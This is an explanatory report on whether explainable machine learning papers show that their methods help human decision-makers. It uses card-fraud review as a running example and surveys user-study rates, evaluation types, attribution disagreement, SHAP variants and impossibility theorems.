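# Do explainability papers show that their methods explain anything to a human decision-maker?

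## What explanation methods produce and what their papers would have to show

Explainable machine learning is research that tries to describe why a trained model gives the outputs it gives. Banks, hospitals and online shops use models that combine so many variables, in such complicated ways, that nobody can follow them by inspection. The field mainly produces explanation methods, which take a model, and usually one input, and return something simpler, such as a short list of the variables that counted most. Papers that propose a new method often justify it by its benefit to users. They argue that a doctor or a fraud analyst who can see why the model produced its output should make better decisions with it.

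Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that papers called their models interpretable without argument and without defining the word, and that the papers' motives for doing so varied and sometimes conflicted. The complaint still applies. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to survey 617 explainability papers from the 2023 and 2024 rounds of three leading machine-learning conferences. They found that 77% proposed a new method, but only 11% contained any formal definition of what an explanation should achieve, and a similar share included a user study.

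### A payment under review

Suppose a model scores every card payment at an online shop for its risk of fraud, and an analyst decides whether to block or release the payments that the model is unsure about. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, worked with a large merchant that runs a system of this sort. The merchant's model, a random forest (many decision trees whose outputs are pooled), gives each payment a score between 0 and 1000. Payments under 500 go through automatically and those above 617 fail automatically. The ones in between go to an analyst, who sees the billing and shipping addresses, the items, the location of the buyer's internet connection and the history of the card, along with the score. The analyst spends about a minute on each. Roughly 15% of these payments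 are in fact fraudulent. Releasing a fraudulent one costs the merchant the goods and a surcharge, while blocking an honest one may cost the sale and perhaps the customer. (Real analysts can also pass a payment up to a senior colleague, at a considerable cost in time.)

Different kinds of explanation would add different things to this screen. A feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to the score. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) showed analysts at the same merchant the six largest contributions in plain language, with red for inputs that pushed the score towards fraud and green for inputs that pulled it away. The numbers came from three methods. LIME fits a simple model to the complicated model's behaviour around a single payment. SHAP divides the score among the inputs using a formula from game theory. TreeInterpreter works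 only on tree-based models. A saliency map is a feature attribution drawn over the input as a heatmap, which suits images and curves better than tables. If the model read a chart of the card's spending over the past month, the analyst would see that chart with the stretch that drove the score highlighted.

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. The analyst might read that the payment would have scored below 500 if its shipping address had matched the billing address.

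Other methods show the user past cases. Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts*, designed a display and tried it out with fraud analysts at a Dutch bank. The display places a new alert in a scatter plot among the most similar earlier transactions and colours each earlier transaction by whether it turned out to be fraud.

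Concept-based explanations use terms from the decision-maker's profession instead of the model's raw inputs. In *Teaching the Machine to Explain Itself using Domain Knowledge*, Balayan, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) propose a method in which the analyst would see labels such as "Suspicious Items" or "Suspicious Payment", from a list the researchers drew up with fraud analysts. Their neural network learns to predict these labels as an intermediate step in predicting fraud. In *ConceptDistil*, Bento, Moreira and colleagues (2022) instead train a second network that uses the concepts to imitate the score of any existing fraud model. The analyst sees which concepts are present in the payment and, separately, how much each contributed to the score. The separation matters because a payment can have a garbled address that hardly affects the score.

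Most of these explanations are post-hoc, meaning they are computed for a model that already exists. The network of Balayan and colleagues, which produces its own concepts, is an exception. The alternative to post-hoc explanation is to build a model that people can read. If the fraud score were the sum of a short list of points, such as 40 for a new device and 25 for a foreign card, the analyst could check the addition, and the model would be its own explanation. Moshkovitz and colleagues prefer such models where feasible, but nobody knows how to build a language model that way. Lipton pointed out that even a linear model with enough inputs, or a deep enough decision tree, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

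### Who the explanation is for

Several groups of people have an interest in why a payment scored 580. *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) distinguishes six roles around a machine-learning system, including its creators, the "executors" who make decisions informed by it, the people those decisions affect, and the examiners who audit it. For the fraud model, these would be the engineers, the analyst, the customer whose card the shop refused, and perhaps a regulator. An explanation can be useful to one of them and useless to another. An honest customer can learn from the counterfactual about the shipping address what to do differently next time, and so can a fraudster. It is much less obvious that the counterfactual helps the analyst decide about the payment on the screen.

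This report is concerned with explanations for the decision-maker, the person who considers the model's output when choosing an action. Jesus and colleagues mean the same kind of person when they refer to a judge, a doctor or a fraud analyst. Auditors also count as decision-makers when their inspection ends in a decision of their own, such as whether the merchant may keep using the model. Engineers who debug the model do not count, so a paper showing that a method helps an engineer find a bug has not yet shown whether it helps the analyst.

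### Four links between an output and a better decision

For a paper to establish that its method explains something to the analyst, and that the analyst is better off for it, four things have to hold:

1. The explanation answers a question that the paper has stated.
2. It reflects what drives the model's output. Researchers call this faithfulness, and sometimes correctness or fidelity.
3. The person who reads it understands it.
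4. That person then decides better than with the score alone.

Papers commonly give evidence for one or two of these and leave the reader to assume the others, but none of them is safe to assume.

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) argue in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* that an explanation method has an "interpretation" only if what it computes is clearly linked to some intuitive question that people have. Counterfactual explanations have one, since anybody can understand the question of which change would have led to a different output. Feature attributions supposedly identify the inputs that were important, but different attribution methods give very different lists for the same prediction, so they cannot all be formalizing the same notion of importance. At the merchant, Jesus and colleagues found that the six-feature lists from SHAP and TreeInterpreter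 overlapped by 53%, or about three features in six. Two analysts reviewing the same payment with the same score would therefore be pointed to partly different evidence, depending on which method the merchant had installed.

An explanation can also give a true answer to a clear question and have nothing to do with the model. Suppose the analyst asks how earlier payments like this one turned out, and the software fetches the past payments whose details are closest. The answer may be accurate, but the software finds it without using the model. Weerts and colleagues illustrate this problem with a decision tree whose first rule checks whether the amount exceeds $10,000. Two payments that match in every detail except the amount can fall on opposite sides of that threshold. The search treats them as similar, but the model sends them down different branches and may apply quite different rules to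 them, so its record on one is weak evidence about its reliability on the other. Weerts and colleagues propose instead counting two payments as similar when their SHAP explanations are similar.

People may not understand an explanation even when it is faithful. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) invented the model themselves, so they knew the right explanation. Their simulated AI sorted curves into two classes according to whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley, and a heatmap marked the stretch. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer on 20 more without feedback. Among the 51 people whose heatmaps were fully correct, average accuracy was 69%, where guessing would give 50%. Some scored high, while others stayed near chance. Only 14 of the 51 could name the feature that separated the classes. The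 curves were noisy, so even someone who knew the rule might have missed a few, but that does not explain why a large group learned next to nothing from a correct explanation. Baer and colleagues could not say why these participants failed. Participants had to work out for themselves what about the marked stretch mattered, and an analyst who sees "time since last transaction" at the top of a list has some of the same work to do.

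The last gap is between understanding a model and making good decisions with it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked members of the public to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, but the experiment varied whether people could see the model's workings and whether it used two inputs or eight. People who saw the workings of the two-input model were best at guessing what it would predict, so in that sense they understood it. They did not follow its predictions any more closely than the others did, although the model was more accurate than they were and following it would have improved their estimates. On two odd apartments, with more bathrooms than bedrooms, the model's price was far too high, and people who could see its workings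 were less likely to correct it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload, because the difference almost disappeared when they added a line of text that flagged the apartments as unusual. The participants were lay people, so the experiment does not show how often the same thing happens to professionals, but it does show that people can understand a model without using it well.

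An explanation can also fail at the same point by telling people what they already know. Moshkovitz and colleagues mention a saliency map that correctly marks a breast lesion on a scan after the radiologist has found it. The map is accurate and easy to read, but it doesn't help the radiologist reach a diagnosis.

For a merchant who only wants fewer losses, a well-run test of decisions would be enough, without the first three links. But such a test doesn't show that an improvement came from explaining the model. Similar past payments, chosen with no regard to the model, could well make an analyst more accurate simply because they are further evidence about the payment. A paper that credits the improvement to its explanation of the model therefore has to show all four links.

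### Three kinds of evaluation

The usual terms for sorting the evidence come from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which divides evaluations by who takes part and what they do.

In application-grounded evaluation, experts do the real task or part of it. For example, doctors make diagnoses, and the researcher checks whether the explanations help them catch more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, the help that an explanation written by another person would have given. Of the three kinds of evaluation, only this one provides direct evidence about the fourth link. Both experiments at the merchant are of this kind. They had three professional analysts review real past payments, but they differed in how closely they matched the real task. Jesus and colleagues adjusted their sample so that half of the payments were fraudulent,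 and allowed analysts only to accept or decline. Amarasinghe and colleagues kept the true fraud rate of 15% and restored the option to escalate, reasoning that an analyst who expects little fraud may behave differently when half the queue is fraudulent.

Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks that lay people can do. Participants might pick the better of two explanations, or say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. In forward simulation, the task that Baer and colleagues used, participants predict the model's output from the input and the explanation. Such experiments are cheaper and allow many more participants, and Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend them for general questions, such as which forms of explanation people can understand under severe time pressure. They are a reasonable way to test the third link, but using them to test the fourth is harder to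 justify. Amarasinghe and colleagues object that hardly anyone's job consists of predicting a model's output. The fraud analyst, for example, already has the score on the screen.

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher picks a formal property as a stand-in for the quality of an explanation, such as how few inputs it mentions, and computes it. Bento and colleagues measured how closely their concept-based network reproduced the scores of the fraud models it was imitating, and reached 97% fidelity for a neural network and 91% for a model made of decision trees. The "simulated user experiment" of Weerts and colleagues is also functionally grounded, because it replaced the analyst with a formula based on the assumption that an analyst's suspicion rises with the share of fraud among the neighbouring cases.

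Doshi-Velez and Kim accept this kind of work for methods that are still immature and for cases where an experiment on people would be unethical. They think it is best used after someone has validated the type of model or the formal property on people, so that a better score can reasonably stand for a better explanation. A fidelity of 97% is good evidence that one network closely imitates another. It is evidence that an analyst will block the right payments only if an experiment has linked fidelity to analysts' decisions.

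## How often papers test their explanations on people

Published estimates of the share of explainability papers that include a user study range from 0.7% to 22%. A user study here means any test in which people look at the explanations and researchers record how they respond. All the estimates are low, but they measure different things, so they support different complaints about the field.

### The counts

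Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) made an early, informal count in *Explainable AI*, using a workshop reading list of 23 papers that researchers had sent in as relevant. Fourteen were on the topic and presented something testable. Four of those 14, including a paper on LIME by its inventors, used data from experiments on people. Miller and colleagues called the scan only illustrative, but thought it fitted their wider impression that AI researchers were building explanations for themselves rather than for the intended users.

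Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) conducted a larger survey in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*. They searched the titles of papers at twelve large computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020, found 312 that introduced an explanation method, and read the main text of each. Of these, 22% included a user study. Fewer than a quarter of those used experts in the field of application, so only about 5% of the papers tested their method on anyone like the fraud analyst.

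A third of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that look sensible. Such examples are unreliable because authors can pick them, and because nobody can tell by looking whether a strange explanation comes from a fault in the model or in the explanation method. Over the period, fewer papers relied on anecdote alone and slightly more measured something, but the share with a user study stayed at around 20%.

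Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, found a similar figure for counterfactual methods alone. Of 100 such methods, 21% had been tested with users. Only seven of the 100 papers compared the new method with a rival one on people. The others give no evidence from people that the new way of computing a counterfactual is better than the old way, though they may well show that a counterfactual is better than no explanation.

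Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 617 more recent papers from the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed to do. By this count, 56% of the papers claimed to test faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation reflects the model, while 11% claimed to include a user study.

The lowest estimate comes from *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025). Working with a librarian, the team searched the research database Scopus for titles and abstracts that mentioned explainable AI or a similar term, and found 18,254 papers. Of these, 253 also had a phrase about testing on people in the title or abstract. The team checked those by hand and found that 128 included a human evaluation, 109 did not and 16 were off topic.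 The 128 papers are 0.7% of the 18,254. Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, that they had expected 30% or 40%.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Suh and colleagues' count of 128 is a minimum, because they examined only the 253 papers that passed a keyword filter. They calculated their percentage as if none of the other 18,001 contained a human study. The filter required a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". An abstract that reports "a user study with 40 participants" would not match, because neither "study" nor "participant" was a search term. The filter would also miss a paper that describes its user study in the body but not in the abstract.

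Other reviews suggest that the true number is much higher. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, did search for "user study" and "participant" and found 97 papers with human evaluations in only nine conferences over five years. Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, found 82 in healthcare alone, after excluding studies that simulated the AI or recruited people with no relevant knowledge.

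The healthcare review also allows a rough estimate for other fields. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues first searched across all subjects, and 1,346 papers passed an initial screening of titles and abstracts for user studies. Of these, 274 were about healthcare, and 82 of those (30%) passed a full reading. Another 967 were about other subjects. If 30% of those would also have passed, the total would be around 370, nearly three times what Suh and colleagues counted. This estimate also starts from abstracts, so it is probably too low, but 370 is still only 2% of 18,254. Suh and colleagues similarly defend their count by noting that the share would be only 7% even if their search had missed nine out of ten studies.

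Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the denominator. The 18,254 papers include every one with the search terms in its title or abstract. That would include a paper in which a hydrologist trains a model to predict floods, then runs SHAP to see which variables mattered. Such a paper proposes no explanation method and isn't meant to help a decision-maker, so it is odd to count it as a failure to test on people. Suh and colleagues accept that some scientific work like this needs no human evaluation. They suppose it is a small minority, but they did not count it. Nauta and colleagues avoided the problem by computing their percentages only over papers that introduce a method.

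Suh and colleagues also conclude that nearly half of the papers that directly claim human explainability (109 of 237) never test the claim. But their filter selected abstracts that mention human testing or feedback, which is different from claiming that people will understand the explanations. A paper can describe its explanations as clear to analysts without using any of the search terms.

The difference between Nauta and colleagues' 22% and Moshkovitz and colleagues' 11% could just as well reflect the choice of conferences as a decline since 2020. Moshkovitz and colleagues also applied their questions to explainability papers from two other 2025 conferences, and found user studies in 19% of those from the computer vision conference and 20% of those from the language processing conference. Nauta and colleagues had included earlier years of both. The subject matter may have shifted too. Mechanistic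 interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside a neural network, now accounts for 19% of the papers at the three machine-learning conferences, and its authors often have no outside user in mind. Neither survey covered conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 22 of them (88%). A sample that small is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere between about 70% and 96%. With 20 questions, it averages roughly one check per question, so it shows almost nothing about the model's accuracy on the user-study question. Errors matter more when the thing being counted is rare. If the model wrongly reported a user study in 12% of the papers that had none, the resulting figure would be about 12% even if no paper had one.

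An error that bad is unlikely, because a user study is easy to recognise in a text and the share stayed between 9% and 11% in each of the six conference rounds. A consistent mistake would also produce a steady share, however. The 11% is best read as "roughly one in ten".

The best estimates of how often new methods come with a test on people are 22% for work up to 2020, based on researchers reading the papers themselves, and roughly one in ten for recent work at the main machine-learning conferences. The 0.7% is the share of papers on explainable AI that both claim human testing in the abstract and turn out to contain it, so it does not show that 99% of explanation methods are untested.

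None of these surveys separates out the papers that claim to help a decision-maker, so nobody knows what share of those papers tested the claim. The share is probably lower than the counts of user studies suggest, because a user study doesn't have to involve a decision. Rong and colleagues classified 97 papers, and only about 20 measured how well people performed a task with the AI's help. The rest measured things like trust, understanding and ease of use.

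### What practitioners report

Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used post-hoc explanations. Only four had run a user study, and 15 said they had not known how to check the quality of the explanations. Almost a quarter had not evaluated whether the explanations were correct, and most of that group assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations. Yet 26 of the 34 said the method had helped them significantly or moderately, and only one said it had not helped at all.

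The 26 should not be dismissed, because people who use SHAP to look for a bug and find one have good grounds for calling it helpful, even if they can't say how faithful it is in general. Debugging was a goal for about half of the respondents, and understanding patterns in data was a goal for slightly more. "Enhancing trust" was as common a goal as understanding data, but answers about that goal are much weaker evidence, because an explanation that looks convincing will raise trust whether or not it is right.

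Moshkovitz and colleagues warn of selection bias, since people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to fill in the survey. They also cite earlier research in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations that they misunderstood and misused. Most of the 34 respondents were academics reporting on projects in which they had applied the methods themselves. The survey did not include the people who receive the explanations, such as the analyst with a minute to spend on each payment. But 44.1% of respondents had found it hard to understand the results or explain them to end users.

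### Whether a methods paper owes a user study

Many researchers would argue that a paper proposing a method need not test it on people. A computer scientist may be good at devising algorithms but bad at running experiments, so it seems reasonable to leave the experiments to someone trained for them. Even Miller and colleagues, who complained about the lack of human data, did not want every paper to include a behavioural experiment, and thought automatic measures legitimate in early development. Nauta and colleagues collect further arguments. Testing too early can lead researchers to abandon a good idea because its execution is still poor, and small changes in a method's settings can generate thousands of different explanations, far more than anyone could show to participants.

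Leaving human tests to later work is fine only if someone eventually runs them, and the record is not good. Of the 361 papers that Nauta and colleagues reviewed, 312 introduced a method and only 49 applied or evaluated existing methods without adding another. Human-computer interaction researchers do test explanations, but Rong and colleagues found that they often study well-known methods such as LIME and SHAP, so a new method that never becomes popular may never be tested.

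A more practical objection to user studies is their cost. In computer security, the users are analysts much like those at the merchant, and their time is expensive. *SoK* (2022), a review of explainable machine learning in that field, found user studies in 14% of papers, with a median of eight participants. Suh and colleagues reply that the standard datasets for measuring accuracy also took great effort to collect, and that no pharmaceutical company would sell a drug without clinical trials. The drug comparison is fairer to a company selling an explanation tool to hospitals than to a paper, since chemists routinely publish new compounds without testing them on patients. However, those chemists do not usually claim that the compounds cure anyone. A shortage of money is a good reason not to run a study, but it does not support the claim that the study would have tested.

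For some claims, a user study would be the wrong test. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that better performance by users does not show that an explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes how the model works. A heatmap could have nothing to do with how a fraud model works, but happen to look sensible when the model is right and garbled when it is wrong. Analysts who followed the model only when the heatmap looked sensible would make better decisions, even though the heatmap was a false account of the model. Nauta and colleagues also cite researchers who worry that participants favour simple explanations that match their expectations, which would penalise a method that truthfully reports something complicated. A paper that claims only faithfulness should therefore test faithfulness, and a user study would not replace that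 test.

The case for an exemption is clearest for research on model internals that aims to understand how neural networks work. Moshkovitz and colleagues explicitly limit their criticism to methods that claim to be useful to stakeholders. But Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, describe growing concern that much of the research on model internals has had no practical effect. They want researchers to judge it by whether its insights enable concrete decisions and interventions outside interpretability research, though they say they do not mean to downplay exploratory work. Their standard is broader than a user study, since an engineer who used a finding about a model's internals to fix the model would presumably meet it.

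Most of these positions share a principle that Doshi-Velez and Kim set out in 2017: "The claim of the research should match the type of the evaluation." By this principle, a paper that claims to compute SHAP values faster should report timings and check that the values are the same. A paper that claims its explanations help fraud analysts catch more fraud should report an experiment with analysts, or at least with people doing a similar task. Whether a paper needs a user study therefore depends on what it claims, not on its topic or the researchers' field.

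The principle is awkward to apply because many papers make the claim about people only in passing. Srinivas (2026), one of the people behind the 617-paper survey, recalls in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* that authors commonly motivated their work by "high-stakes critical applications" or user trust, and that he saw very few real demonstrations. If a paper's introduction says that doctors need explanations but its experiments measure only fidelity, the authors can answer that doctors were mentioned only as background. That answer is acceptable if the paper says plainly that the benefit to doctors is a hypothesis, but not if the abstract says that the method "helps" them.

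Suh and colleagues go further. They treat an explanation as a signal, and would not call it an explanation until someone has confirmed that the signal arrived. That seems too strict as a rule for every paper, because earlier experiments can sometimes supply the confirmation, as Doshi-Velez and Kim allow. But where no such experiment exists, designers' intuitions are a poor substitute. Many designers of counterfactual methods assume that people prefer explanations that change fewer inputs. Keane and colleagues report that when a group at the University of Ulm tested this, people preferred explanations with two or three changes to those with one.

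## Finding the question that a method answers

Suppose the fraud analyst sees "billing address abroad: +0.25" next to a payment. Nobody can check whether 0.25 is correct, or whether it helps, until someone says what it measures. Bordt and colleagues complain that papers introducing new explanation methods often skip this step, describing such a number as a feature's "importance" and moving on to their experiments.

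Bordt and colleagues suggest treating explanation methods as a kind of statistic. An ordinary statistic, such as the mean, takes something too large to grasp, like the incomes of a whole country, and returns something small. An explanation method does the same to a trained model. They define a "statistic of a function" as a map

F : 𝓕(ℝᵈ) × 𝓟(ℝᵈ) × ℝᵈ → ℝᵏ

Here F takes a model f with d inputs, a probability distribution over possible inputs, and one particular input x, and returns k numbers. At the merchant, f would be the fraud model, the distribution would describe the payments the shop usually receives, and x would be the payment on the screen. SHAP and LIME fit this definition, and so does a search for the closest payment with a different outcome. A model's error rate fits too, since a statistic need not depend on x. The definition is so permissive that a procedure that always returned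 the number 7, whatever the model, would also qualify.

A statistic can inform people only if it has an interpretation, meaning that it formalizes an intuitive concept and the relationship between the two is clear. The intuitive concept is whatever a person had in mind before any mathematics was involved, such as "what would have to be different for this payment to go through?"

### How to argue for an interpretation

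Nobody can strictly prove that a formula captures an intuitive concept, because the concept has no formal definition to compare the formula with. Bordt and colleagues describe two arguments from philosophy that come close to such a proof.

The convergence argument shows that several independent attempts to formalize the same concept are equivalent. In the 1930s, logicians proposed quite different definitions of a computable function, including ones based on Turing's machines and Church's lambda calculus. The definitions turned out to cover exactly the same functions, which is good evidence that they had captured the concept.

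An argument by derivation starts from properties that any formalization of a concept ought to have, and shows that only one candidate has them all. The standard example is Cox's theorem, which derives the rules of probability from requirements on how strongly a reasonable person should believe something given the evidence.

People can misread a statistic even when it has a clear interpretation. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, assuming that the null hypothesis (usually, that there is no effect) is true. Scientists regularly misread it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Bordt and colleagues argue that the danger is greater for explanation methods that have no agreed interpretation, because users have to make one up. In their examples, people assume that a feature with zero attribution was irrelevant, that a model is fair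 if a protected characteristic gets zero attribution, or that attributions reveal causes in the real world.

### Counterfactuals and anchors

Two kinds of explanation pass their test, counterfactuals and anchors. An anchor is a rule that the input satisfies, and other inputs that satisfy it usually get the same output. For example, an anchor for a blocked payment might be "card added today and more than three purchases this hour", with the information that the model blocks 96% of payments that satisfy the rule. According to Bordt and colleagues, anchors formalize the idea that similar cases should get the same label. Both kinds of explanation also have clear limits. A counterfactual for one payment does not show what would have to change about another, and an anchor covers only the payments that satisfy its rule.

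The answer to a clear question may still contain little information. Bordt and von Luxburg studied this problem in later work with Günther, Szabados and colleagues, *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025). They imagine a user who knows the type of model, for instance a decision tree, and has seen its output for one input. They call an explanation informative if it lets this user rule out some pattern of predictions on other inputs. For decision trees of unlimited depth, ordinary counterfactuals rule out nothing. The analyst learns that this payment would have passed with a matching address, but a complicated enough tree could still block the altered payment if it were one cent larger.

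There are two exceptions, in which the analyst learns about a whole region of payments. The first is a counterfactual that is guaranteed to be the closest one, because every payment closer to the original than that gets the same decision as the original. In practice, counterfactuals come from search procedures that don't guarantee this. The second is an anchor that holds for 100% of the payments it covers.

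This standard is demanding because the user must be able to rule something out with certainty, whatever the model. Real trees have limited depth, and Günther and colleagues prove that counterfactuals, anchors and SHAP values are informative for such trees. But their proof for trees of depth K relies on having more than 2ᴷ example inputs, which is over a million at depth 20, so "informative" may not mean much for trees that deep. They recommend giving users more information, such as how stable the model's decision is around the input. An analyst who only wants to know about one specific change to one payment doesn't need that, because the counterfactual already states how that change affects the model's decision.

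### How much attribution methods disagree

Feature attribution fails the test, according to Bordt and colleagues. Where the definitions of computability converged, attribution methods diverge.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured the divergence. They first interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. Hardly any expected the raw numbers to match, but they counted it as disagreement when the top features differed, came in a different order, or had opposite signs. One recalled a loan denial in which bankruptcy counted towards the denial under one method and against it under another.

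The team then compared six methods on four datasets. The methods agreed less on text than on tabular data. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On a criminal-justice dataset with seven features, the methods' top-five lists seemed to agree better, but any two lists of five out of seven must share at least three. Ten of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. In one case, LIME and a version of SHAP, which had disagreed elsewhere, ranked patches of photographs almost identically, with a correlation of 0.90. But the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which rate each pixel separately, was 0.001.

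Krishna and colleagues also showed conflicting explanations to a second group, about half of them academics, and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

On the tabular datasets, Gradient and SmoothGrad consistently agreed with each other, as did Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs consistently disagreed. A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose a fraud score adds 2 points for each purchase this week and 10 points for each failed password attempt, and a customer has made 30 purchases and one failed attempt. The gradient is the change in score per unit of each feature, so it ranks failed attempts first, 10 to 2. Multiplying by the input gives the points each feature contributed, so it ranks purchases first, 60 to 10. Both rankings are correct.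 An analyst could use the first to predict how another failed attempt would change the score, and the second to see where the present score came from.

### What a SHAP value measures

SHAP raises the same issue in a less obvious form, because a single name covers several different quantities. They all use a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a game among its players:

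φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that does not include feature i, and v(S) is the expected score when only the features in S are known. If we reveal a payment's features one at a time, in random order, and update the expected score after each, the Shapley value φᵢ is the average change when we reveal feature i. The Shapley values of all the features add up to the difference between the payment's score and the average score.

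The formula does not specify how to calculate the expected score when some features are unknown. The model needs a value for every input, so the missing ones must be filled in. One option is to draw them from all payments (the marginal distribution). The other is to draw them only from payments that share the known feature values (the conditional distribution).

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show with a tiny example how much this matters. In terms of the merchant, let the first feature be 1 if the card is foreign and the second be 1 if the billing address is abroad. The two always occur together, and each is present in half of all payments. The model's score is simply equal to the first feature, so it ignores the billing address. For a payment with both features present, the expected scores are:

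| Known features | Missing features drawn from the marginal distribution | Missing features drawn conditionally |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Foreign card only | 1 | 1 |
| Billing address only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Two features can be revealed in only two orders. In the marginal column, revealing the card raises the expected score by 0.5 in either order, and revealing the address never changes it, so the attributions are 0.5 for the card and 0 for the address. In the conditional column, whichever feature comes first raises the expected score by 0.5, because a foreign address implies a foreign card. The second adds nothing, so each feature gets the average of 0.5 and 0, which is 0.25.

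The marginal pair, 0.5 and 0, measures how much each value that went into the model moved its output away from the average. The conditional pair, 0.25 and 0.25, measures how much learning each fact about the payment changes the score one should expect. An auditor asking whether the model uses the billing address needs the marginal pair, and the conditional pair would mislead them. The conditional pair is more useful to someone who has only part of the record and wants to guess the score.

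Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal version is the right one for explaining a model, because it corresponds to intervening on the model's inputs. They report that SHAP's inventors defined it with conditional expectations and used marginal ones only as an approximation. In their view, researchers who then approximated the conditional expectations more closely made SHAP less suitable for explaining a model.

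To fill in the table for the marginal version, though, the model had to score payments with a foreign card and a domestic address, which never occur. A second model whose score equals the billing-address feature would give every real payment the same score as the first, but its marginal attributions would be reversed, with 0 for the card and 0.5 for the address. Its conditional attributions would stay at 0.25 each. The reversal is a fault if the user cares only about how the model scores real payments, but not if the user cares about its internal rule.

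*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes another version, which takes into account how features influence each other in the world, so a feature also gets credit for the effects that changing it has through other features. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares such variants in a study with fraud analysts and lists seven ways of filling in missing features. These include using a fixed reference payment and using a sample restricted to payments that received a particular output.

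Even when it is clear which version a paper uses, the result is easy to misread. Suppose a model's score equals its only feature, f(x) = x, and the input is exactly average. The attribution is the score minus the average score, which is 0, even though the score depends entirely on x. Janzing and colleagues defend results of this kind because a feature at its average does not contribute to a deviation from the average. That correctly answers their question, but an analyst who sees "amount: 0" next to a payment of average size could easily think the model ignores the amount.

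### What SHAP values cannot reveal

Professional researchers make the same mistake. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the survival results. The paper proves that inferences like this are unsafe for a whole family of attribution methods.

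The family consists of methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the model's average output over some baseline set of inputs. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of terms, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own term. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

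The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the model responds when one feature changes within some range around its present value. For instance, the user may want to know whether the score goes up or down as the amount increases. The user sees only the attributions and applies some rule to decide between the two possibilities. Let the sensitivity of the rule be its worst-case chance of recognizing an increasing model, and its specificity the worst-case chance of recognizing a decreasing one. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

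specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A rule that recognizes every increasing model at least 80% of the time must therefore have a specificity of 20% or less. The user could do just as well by answering "increasing" 80% of the time without looking at the explanation.

The proof relies on completeness, which in a model with only one feature requires the attribution to equal the score minus the average score. Suppose that feature is the payment amount, and the score increases with it around the payment the analyst is looking at. If we change the model to give much higher scores to very large payments, but leave it the same around this payment, the average goes up and the attribution goes down. With a big enough change, the attribution becomes zero or negative, even though the score still increases with the amount around this payment.

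The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its present value and that at least some of the baseline lies outside the range in question. The same argument would work for a feature with many separate values, but not for a yes-or-no feature such as whether two addresses match. The theorem also assumes a type of model flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with a different one outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition. The merchant's random forest does not strictly qualify, because its output moves in steps and the proof uses models with sloping outputs, but Günther and colleagues' result about SHAP and deep trees suggests a similar conclusion.

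The result concerns the worst case, so SHAP may still work for the models people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They used the attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but every method was near chance on images.

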